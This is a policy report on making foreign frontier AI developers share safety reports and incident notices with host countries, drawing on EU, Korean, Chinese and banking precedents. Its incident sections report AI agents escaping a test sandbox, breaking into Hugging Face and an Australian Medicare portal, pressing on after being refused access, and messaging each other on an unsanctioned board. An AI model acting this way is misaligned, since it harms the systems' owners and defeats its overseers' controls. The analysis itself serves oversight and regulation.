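Korea's AI Framework Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 36 requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. Under the Act's enforcement decree, the requirement covers a company that has at least 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, or at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. The EU has no such size test for deciding which companies must appoint a representative.

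The Korean representative is more useful to a regulator than a mailing address would be. It submits the results of the company's safety measures under Article 32, and if it breaks the law in doing its job, the Act treats the company as the offender. But the fine for failing to appoint a representative is small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. The minister can also order a company to stop or correct a violation, which may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

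China can act against a foreign AI service without the developer's cooperation, a local representative or a fine it can collect. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if a generative AI service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the national internet regulator notifies the relevant domestic bodies, which take technical measures against it. In practice, Chinese network operators can cut the service off. But blocking a service gives the regulator no information, so the threat of a block gets a host country reports only if the developer wants access to the market enough to supply them.

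| Legal step | EU | Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Placing a model on the EU market | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users | Offering a service to the public in mainland China |
| Local contact | Representative for non-EU providers; most open-source models exempt | Representative for larger foreign companies | None in the Interim Measures |
| Information | Requests under Article 91 | Data demands and investigations under Article 40 | Inspections, including questions about training data |
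| Testing by the state | Evaluation under Article 92 | No separate power to evaluate models | Inspections; the company assesses its own service |
| Sanction | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine of up to 30 million won; order to stop or correct | Technical block on a foreign service |

### Reaching a developer through its customers

Most host countries have none of these powers over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, duties mostly fall on the organisations that use, buy or distribute AI, and four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A banking supervisor can't order a developer in San Francisco to hand over test results, but it can tell the banks it supervises not to rely on a model without them.

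Government purchasing is the simplest way to tie market access to reporting, because it needs no new statute. A ministry can require a supplier by contract to provide a model report, give notice of incidents and let government experts test the model. In the United States, December 2025 guidance from the federal budget office told agencies that buy large language models to obtain documents such as a model card (a short form of model report) and an acceptable-use policy. A smaller government has less to offer a supplier, and if the supplier breaks its promise, the government has only the remedies in the contract.

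Financial regulation goes further. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support a critical or important function, the supplier must accept inspections and audits by the customer and its regulator, and must report developments that could seriously affect the service. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen payments and buys access through a cloud company. The regulator can penalise the bank, the bank can enforce its contract with the cloud company, and the cloud company has to obtain the same promises from the developer. The developer may agree to less, particularly if the cloud company needs the model more than the developer needs another sales channel.

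The same law lets EU authorities designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector. A critical supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms may no longer use it. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is making AI models. A host country could apply this rule directly to frontier developers, so that it had a local subsidiary it could fine.

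Local businesses can also pass information to the regulator. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that, under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules. Such companies see failures in daily use that a regulator would miss, but a company that depends on one developer's model may hesitate to report that developer.

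A host can also act through app stores and search engines. The European Commission sent questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta on 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). It sent them under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. These companies can make an app hard to find, but they don't have the test results for the model it uses.

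### What the United States required of foreign banks after BCCI

Customers can obtain only what a developer agrees to give them. American bank law offers a more demanding model, which requires a foreign company to satisfy the host country before entering its market.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. No single authority supervised the whole group. In the United States, BCCI had secretly gained control of a Washington banking company. The Federal Reserve had approved the purchase of that company in 1981 after the investors assured it that BCCI would not control the company. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991 after evidence of massive fraud emerged.

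Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act that November, requiring foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch in the United States. The Federal Reserve could approve a branch only if the home country comprehensively supervised the bank's worldwide business and the bank had supplied the information needed to judge the application. It could also consider whether the bank had given adequate assurances that it would keep supplying information about its operations and affiliates. If the home country's supervision proved inadequate, the Federal Reserve could close the bank's American offices.

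The main difference from the AI Act is that a foreign bank cannot enter the US market until the Federal Reserve makes a positive finding, so delay hurts the applicant. Under the Act, a developer can sell its model in the EU without approval, and the Commission must build a case to stop the sale. An approval system for models would give a host's officials more leverage to obtain a model report, but they would have to read it quickly enough to avoid delaying every release.

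A host country that strictly applied banking's test of home supervision to AI would have to turn away every American model, because the United States has no federal law that supervises frontier developers. Congress faced a milder form of this problem with foreign banks, and in 1996 it let the Federal Reserve admit a bank whose home authorities were "actively working" towards full supervision. A host could make a similar exception for AI, perhaps requiring extra reporting from the developer in the meantime.

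The condition on information is easier to apply to AI, because a developer can meet it whatever its home government does. A host country would require the developer to make a standing commitment to provide model reports and incident notices, and could end the developer's access if the developer broke that commitment. In 1981, the Federal Reserve had an assurance about BCCI but no good way to check it, which shows the limits of such promises.

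### Where market access gives no hold

A model that a developer uses only in-house may never trigger a host's rules. Kwon and Casper (2026) suggest in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU's AI Act might still apply, because it covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use". But the Act's definition requires that use to be in the Union, so it doesn't obviously cover a developer that runs a model only in its San Francisco office.

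The escaped agents have made it urgent for the Commission to decide whether the Act covers models before they go on the market. The companies can argue that the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. According to Arab48, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a planned trial and does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission's argument is much stronger for a model that was already on the market when its agent escaped than for one that the company had never released.

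Even with a favourable ruling, the Commission would have too little information. Kwon and Casper note that internal models generate none of the user reports, outside research and press coverage that released models do. Until a model goes on the market, the main document the AI Office has under the Code of Practice is the developer's general safety framework. The Commission knew to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their agents because the companies themselves had disclosed them.

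Open-weight models cause the opposite problem of spreading too widely, because anyone can download and run the published weights. A regulator could order the developer to delete its download page, but it can't effectively recall a model once thousands of people hold copies. The host has the most leverage before publication, when it can still insist on tests and documents. Afterwards it can act only against local cloud companies, download sites and users. Few governments are ready for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combines open-source governance with data governance and supply-chain security.

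A model can also reach the EU through a company in a third country. An app maker in Singapore, for example, might build a product on an American model and sell it in France. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the American developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's permitted distribution. In that case, the app maker becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, but it can't report on the training data or the safety tests because it never saw them.

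A fine has little effect on a developer with no office or assets in the country. France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without an office in the EU, €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with its order. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so the authority can collect only from assets or payments within its reach. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, which makes fines easier to collect from them than from a developer that serves Europe entirely from abroad.

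In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so Italians could still download and run them without the app.

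## Filing the same safety report at home and abroad

A host that can fine a developer or bar it from the market still has to decide what to ask for. The least demanding option is mirror filing, in which the developer gives the host only a copy of what it already files at home.

"Mirror filing" is a descriptive label with no legal definition. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act uses it, and AI governance researchers have no settled name for the practice. For decades, foreign companies have similarly sent American securities regulators the disclosures they make at home. A host that receives a copy does not have to treat it as compliance with the host's own rules and can still demand more.

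### From the home filing to the host's copy

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to send its safety reports to other governments, so a host would have to build a procedure from separate existing rules. Suppose a large developer in California releases a new model and Australia wants its safety report. Australia would first have to specify which home filing triggers the duty to report. The obvious choice is the published transparency report required by section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 on safety documents, but that report is already public and only summarises the risk findings.

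The fullest account of the model is probably the model report that a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice gives to the AI Office, and the EU, like Australia, is a host. Australia would therefore learn more from a rule covering any safety document that the developer gives to any government. The rule could also cover the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which matter for unreleased models like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

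Next, the rule would name one office to receive the documents, so that they don't sit unread in a general inbox as OpenAI's notice about Medicare did. California's emergency office must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A host could choose a regulator, which can act on a report, or its national AI institute, which is more likely to understand it.

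SB 53 and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* both tie the first report to the model's release, so the host's deadline could be the same day. Corrections need a separate deadline. Under the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming it. The update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. An official in Canberra could use these details to check that she has the same version as her counterpart in Brussels.

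SB 53 imposes no general duty on developers to correct a transparency report after release, so a host that copied only California's rules might hold a report the developer knows is out of date.

The safety report could have two parts. A core section, identical in every country, would identify the model and set out the tests, results, safeguards and outside evaluations. A local annex would cover what a particular country needs, such as test results in Korean or an emergency contact for officials in Seoul.

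Developers who redact a document published under SB 53 must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the original text for five years. The Code is stricter about the AI Office's copy of a model report, allowing only redactions that national security law requires. A host could apply the EU's standard to its own copy and require developers to explain any remaining redactions, as California does.

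The rule must also cover false statements. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The wording does not limit this to statements made in California, so a lie in an Australian filing might violate it. But only California's Attorney General could bring the case, so Australia would need its own rule against false filings to have any control over enforcement.

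### Sending an identical copy

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, uses something close to an identical-copy rule for foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States. A company files *Form 6-K*, which is little more than a cover page with its name and address, the month and a signature, and attaches documents it has already produced. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2018), the form covers material information that a company makes public under its home country's law, files publicly under stock exchange rules, or distributes to holders of its securities. An SEC rule requires the company to send the information "promptly" after it becomes public.

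Form 6-K is workable because the SEC asks for so little on it. The company's extra cost is mostly translation and legal review. The information is public, so nobody has to keep it secret. The company also "furnishes" the report instead of "filing" it, which gives American investors one fewer way to sue over a false statement, although general fraud law still applies.

The SEC can require little in the form because it supplements an annual report, usually on Form 20-F, whose contents the SEC prescribes. If a company's home country requires few disclosures, the annual report provides some of the missing information.

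An AI rule copied from Form 6-K alone would not require such an annual report. It would also cover only public information, so the official in Canberra would receive a transparency report that she could have downloaded. But she would gain a dated official record and, if the statute provided one, a remedy for a false report. The record could help investigators establish after an accident what the developer knew and when.

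Anything missing from the home filing would also be missing from the host's copy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a campaign group's assessment of developers, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Filing the same framework in more countries would not fill these gaps. If a model is too small to need a home filing, the host could at least require the developer to declare that no report exists and explain why, so that officials know to ask for one.

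### Adding local annexes to a common core

A host country that wants more than the home country requires can take the home document and add to it. The United States and Canada have done this since 1 July 1991 under their Multijurisdictional Disclosure System. A qualifying company can sell securities in both countries with a prospectus that describes the company and its risks to investors and mainly follows its home country's rules. The system goes beyond mirror filing because each regulator accepts the foreign document in place of most of its own requirements.

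*U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets* (Greene, Beller and colleagues, 2017) traces the U.S.-Canadian Multijurisdictional Disclosure System to a 1985 consultation in which the SEC offered two options. Under a "common prospectus", the countries would agree on one set of contents. Under a "reciprocal prospectus", each would accept whatever the company's home country required. The system that took effect in 1991 combined the two. A Canadian company files its Canadian prospectus inside an American Form F-10, which adds a cover page, signatures, some legal disclosures and exhibits. According to *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a guide by the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, the SEC does not ordinarily review the filing, which can become effective in as few as three or four business days.

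Companies in both countries wanted this system. In his *Opening Statement* as SEC chairman, Breeden (1991) counted more than 100 Canadian companies listed on American markets and about 40 American companies on Canadian exchanges. He also stressed that American fraud law would still apply to every security offered in the United States, and that the two countries' regulators had agreed to exchange evidence from investigations. The system is open only to established companies. To use Form F-10, a Canadian company must have a year's reporting history, a clean record of compliance with its Canadian reporting duties and at least $75 million of shares in public hands.

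The similarity between the two countries' rules also helped. Greene and colleagues point out that Canadian regulators created some of this similarity by adopting new requirements during the negotiations. The greatest remaining burden was that, for some offerings, Canadian companies had to reconcile their accounts with American accounting principles. This burden largely disappeared from 2011, when Canadian companies moved to international accounting standards that the SEC already accepted from foreign companies.

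Frontier AI has no equivalent of accounting standards. Two developers might each report that a model completed 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but use different tasks, numbers of attempts and amounts of computing power. A regulator could receive both reports in the same format and still have no way to compare the models. Most hosts also have little to offer the United States in return, because they have no frontier developers that want easier entry to the American market.

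For other foreign companies, the SEC adopted disclosure standards from an international organisation of securities regulators rather than extending the Canadian arrangement. In 1998 it proposed changes that would probably have abolished that arrangement, and Canadian regulators and companies were among those who objected. This experience is a reason to prefer a common template agreed by many hosts to a series of bilateral deals.

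In 2024, AI policy was far from having a common template for safety reports. That year the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, compared eight policy frameworks, including the EU AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its paper, *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, found that the frameworks referred most often to technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports. Most of the frameworks gave little detail about what these documents should contain. The organisation recommended agreeing early on which models to cover and giving the documents a common form and content.

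The EU Code has since supplied much of the missing detail, though only for developers that sign it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the Code and SB 53 to set out one framework for an imaginary developer, which suggests that a single text could satisfy both regimes. A framework is easier to use under both than a model report because it mostly describes procedures. A model report must present evidence about a particular model, and the two regimes require very different amounts of it.

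### One model report under two sets of rules

This comparison uses an invented report and is not legal advice. Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model above both compute thresholds and signed the EU Code. It publishes a report on the model, commonly called a system card. The card gives scores from 24 tests of biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities, along with the other contents in the table.

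| What the system card contains | SB 53 transparency report | EU Code model report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company website, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Required | Requires expected uses and a description of each version | California: a way for people to contact the company |
| One paragraph on training | Not required | Required, with a comparison with the company's other models | EU: the comparison, the model's intended principles and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) |
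| Scores from 24 tests, with a sentence on each | Meets the duty to summarise assessments and results | Requires all relevant results and the methods behind them | EU: scoring, test conditions, samples and a comparison of risk with and without safeguards |
| A statement that the risks are acceptable | Can form part of the summary | Requires a detailed justification | EU: safety margins, and the conditions under which the justification would fail |
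| A note that an outside firm tested the model, and how far it was involved | Required | Requires the firm's report, where confidentiality allows | EU: the report, the firm's level of access and the reasons for choosing it |
| A summary of safeguards | Covers some of the "other steps" taken under the framework | Requires all safeguards and their limitations | EU: the limitations, and how the company protects the model's weights |
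| Nothing on manipulation | Not required | Requires an assessment | EU: the whole assessment |
| Nothing on future development | Not required | Requires an outline of the next six months | EU: the outline |

The company can complete the Californian report by adding one line with contact details. It has far more to add for the AI Office. The Code asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test:

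5 × 24 = 120 samples.

Each sample from a test of an AI agent may be a long transcript of everything the agent did. The samples let officials check whether the scores mean what the company claims. For example, if a model failed a hacking task because its software tools crashed, officials could see this in the transcript but not in the score.

In this example, almost everything in the Californian report would also fit in the EU report, but most of the EU report has no counterpart in California's. If Australia chose the system card as its common core, most of the evidence would have to go in annexes. Starting with the EU report and removing what Australia doesn't need would be more practical. SB 53 accepts disclosures that form part of a larger document, so the company could prepare its Californian report from the same text.

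Even the EU report would need a short annex for California, because the Code doesn't require a list of supported languages or a public contact. A confidential report to Brussels wouldn't satisfy SB 53, which requires publication. The company would also have to write its summary of internal-use risk separately.

### Sending a notice and giving access on request

Some hosts may not want a full report until they have a reason to read it. The developer could send them a short notice that the report exists and provide the full report on request. A useful notice would include the model's name and version, the governments that hold the report, the tests run, and whether any result crossed a threshold in the developer's framework. Without the last two, officials would have little basis for deciding what to request.

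The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) already requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, and to give them to the AI Office on request. Similarly, an SEC rule in the US exempts some foreign companies from registration if they keep providing the information they disclose at home. Companies used to send this information to the SEC on paper, but since 2008 they have published it electronically in English.

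A model registry would put such notices in one place. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models. China already publishes a list of generative AI services that have filed with the authorities. A registry shared by several hosts could record which models exist and where their reports are kept, without storing the reports itself. The hosts would still have to agree on thresholds for entering models, because the entry rules would determine how complete the registry is.

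The main argument for notices is that few governments have the staff to read everything. Suppose that six developers each release four models a year and update each report twice. A host would receive:

6 × 4 × 3 = 72 documents a year.

If an expert needed ten working days to review each document, reviewing all 72 would take 720 days, more than a year's work for three full-time specialists. A small country may have no specialists to spare, and could use notices to choose the few reports that matter most to it.

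Regulators may benefit from reading more reports than they are ready to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that regulators could require developers to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, even if the regulators have no power to punish the developer or block the model. Officials would gain experience in reviewing safety cases and learn about current safety practice, and the government could add enforcement powers later if it found evidence of serious risk. This is a reasonable first step for a host with little expertise, but only if it assigns people to read the submissions. If it chooses notices to save on staff, its officials miss most of this training.

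| Variant | What the host receives | Work for the host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | The home filing and its updates | Low to set up; reading depends on length | The home filing's omissions |
| Common core with annexes | A shared report and local additions | High, since hosts must agree on the core and check annexes | Slow to negotiate; test results may still not be comparable |
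| Notice with access on request | A short entry, then the report if officials ask | Low until they make a request | Officials may not know what to ask for, or may ask too late |

A host can combine these approaches. It might take identical copies of public documents, notices for most confidential reports, and a full report with a local annex for the few models that its banks or hospitals depend on. Whatever it chooses, developers need a deadline for providing access on request. Otherwise, a developer could spend weeks disputing a request during an incident.

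### Keeping the filings secret

Developers have good reasons to worry about confidential reports going to more governments. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to outline the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. They also ask companies to report material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as scaling laws (measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it) that suggest new ways of improving models. This information would be highly valuable to a competitor. Most host governments could accept copies without it, because an official can judge the results of a biology test without knowing how the company will train its next model.

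She does need to know how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, because a low score from a weak attempt is poor evidence of safety. A developer might regard its testing methods as a trade secret too, but a host that accepts this claim will have trouble interpreting the results. The host could let the developer leave out source code and exact prompts but still require it to report the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and whether the model's safeguards were on.

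Some test transcripts might contain working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen, and sending them to twenty governments would create twenty more places from which someone could steal them. Approved officials could instead read such material on a screen at the developer's local office or a national AI institute. National security law may still prevent an American developer from sharing certain results. If the developer had to describe its redactions, the host would at least know that something was missing, unless the law forbids even the description.

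More recipients also make an ordinary leak more likely. Suppose that each government has a 2 percent chance of leaking a report in a given year, and that the chances are independent. With one recipient, the risk is 2 percent. With ten, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent.

These figures are invented, and real governments differ widely in how well they protect documents. A shared online portal would reduce the number of copies, but an intruder could take every developer's reports at once. Letting officials view the most sensitive pages without downloading them would limit the damage with or without a portal.

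A report can also become public legally, as the emails about the Medicare breach did through Australia's parliament. California addresses part of this problem by exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. The Code says the AI Office will handle information from signatories under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential material. A host without a similar exemption should pass one, and decide what its legislature can see, before it asks for unredacted reports.

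Governments might avoid some of these problems by exchanging the reports, but their own laws limit this. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, and its sharing clause doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only those that have a confidentiality arrangement with it.

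A developer can usually send its own report abroad without waiting for any such arrangement, if export controls and its contracts allow it. To send reports by outside evaluators, it may also need their consent, so a host that wants these reports should ask developers to get that consent before testing begins.

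## Telling host countries about incidents

A late incident report can do real damage because it may describe a security hole that other intruders can still use, whereas a host country usually loses little when a safety report arrives a few days late. Rules on incidents therefore depend heavily on which events trigger the reporting deadline and how long the deadline is.

### The four parts of an incident duty

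According to Schwab and colleagues, an enforceable duty to report incidents has four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers the duty, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. The parts depend on one another. For example, a deadline has no effect if nobody can tell which events start it.

The table compares five sets of rules that matter to American developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the newest, a demand the White House's Super Intelligence Force made in October 2026.

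| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | The same | Serious incident; cyber breaches have their own deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own; Article 55 still applies |
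| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Fine of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A new state office | Same definition as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
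| US federal demand | Federal officials | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | None set |

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague. The list omits cyber breaches, although the Code gives signatories five days to report serious ones. A company whose agent broke into a server but damaged nothing could argue that no serious incident had occurred and that the five-day deadline had therefore never started.

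The Code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company can begin with a short report, update it at least every four weeks, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

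The American state laws have a much narrower trigger. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

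The federal demand is the broadest of the five and the least defined. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and defeats the controls its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. No federal statute on frontier models backs the demand, so a developer that ignores it risks displeasing the White House but faces no set fine.

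None of these rules clearly requires a developer to notify a government outside the United States and the EU, even if the incident happened on that government's own servers.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. For the tests, it had switched off the filters that its public products use to block high-risk cyber activity, and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

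OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

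OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Arnold and Llerena had expected this difficulty in July. Nobody had been killed or injured, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it, so it was unclear whether they had been deceptive. The test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. The last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in that does limited damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

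They also object that the law requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, even though governments want reports partly to find out about such things. METR's investigation supports this objection. METR found that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, which bears directly on whether they had subverted OpenAI's controls. It published this finding 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack, whereas SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report.

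The EU did get its report, but Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) think luck played a part. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, they argue that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. This is plausible given the facts of the case. A released model took part alongside the unreleased one, which makes it harder to claim that the attack was purely a research matter. The victim was a technology company that detected the intrusion and announced it within days. OpenAI had also signed the Code, although the Commission could not yet fine the company. If an incident involved only an unreleased model, an inattentive victim and a developer that had not signed the Code, the AI Office might never receive a report.

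A second case shows how uncertain the duty is. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 did not apply. MLex (2026) reports that by September lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the AI Act needed updating to cover models still in testing.

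### The Medicare breach

OpenAI found the Australian incident while reviewing its past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. The table uses Australian time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was the date in California at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
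| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles meets Sam Altman, who by Marles's account does not mention the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team opens the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
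| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

OpenAI explained in an email quoted by Information Age that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* adds that the agent continued after the portal refused it access to certain information. The agent also visited three other health and crime-statistics sites, where it appears to have read only public material. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

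According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule that allows reports in stages, as the Code does, removes this excuse. But Services Australia then took twelve days to ask for the details OpenAI had offered.

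### What mirror filing would have changed

Each of the rules above can be tested on the Medicare breach. The dates below assume that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August and treat the American rules as if they had already been in force.

| Rule | Would the breach trigger it? | Deadline if so | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | 17 August | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California |
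| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | 15 August | New York |
| US federal demand | Probably | 12 August, or very soon after | Federal officials |

The EU's rules may not cover the incident, because the agent did little damage and ran on an unreleased model. For the American state laws, the relevant facts are that the agent got past Medicare's barriers and that nothing public shows it deceived OpenAI. The federal demand is broad enough to include a hack of this kind. The narrower federal guidance might still exclude it, because an event counts as a control incident only if the agent defeats controls set by its operator. If OpenAI never told the agent to stay out of non-public files, the agent may have defeated only Medicare's controls.

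Suppose that Australia had required developers to copy it on every incident report they filed at home. A copy of OpenAI's Californian filings would have contained nothing about Medicare, because SB 53 did not require a report. A rule covering reports to any government would have done better, if the Code applied. OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, and Australia would have received its copy 24 days earlier than it received the email:

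83 − (54 + 5) = 24 days.

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, and no rule about copying reports could have shortened that time. Even with perfect compliance, the portal would have been open for 59 days before anyone in Canberra heard about it. Faster discovery requires developers to keep good logs and monitor their agents as the agents work, as OpenAI has since begun to do.

Mirror filing to a staffed office could also have saved time after the report arrived. A duty officer could have told the Prime Minister's office the same day instead of nine days later.

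For an incident within its borders, though, a host is better off with a direct duty to notify it than with a copy of a foreign report. A direct duty applies even when the incident doesn't trigger another country's reporting rules. It is also safer, because a report describing an unrepaired security flaw in Medicare, for example, should not go to twenty governments at once. The affected country needs the technical details immediately, but the others can wait until it has fixed the flaw.

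Copies of incident reports are more useful to a host country when the incident happened elsewhere. If OpenAI had sent Australia the report it gave the EU on the Hugging Face incident, Australian officials could have asked whether OpenAI's agents had entered any Australian systems. They might not have got an answer sooner, because OpenAI was already searching its records. But Marles would have had a reason to raise the question with Altman in early September, three weeks after OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach.

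### What Australia has proposed

At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

The plan is less settled than the November announcement suggested. Albanese told reporters that the review recommended mandatory reporting, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

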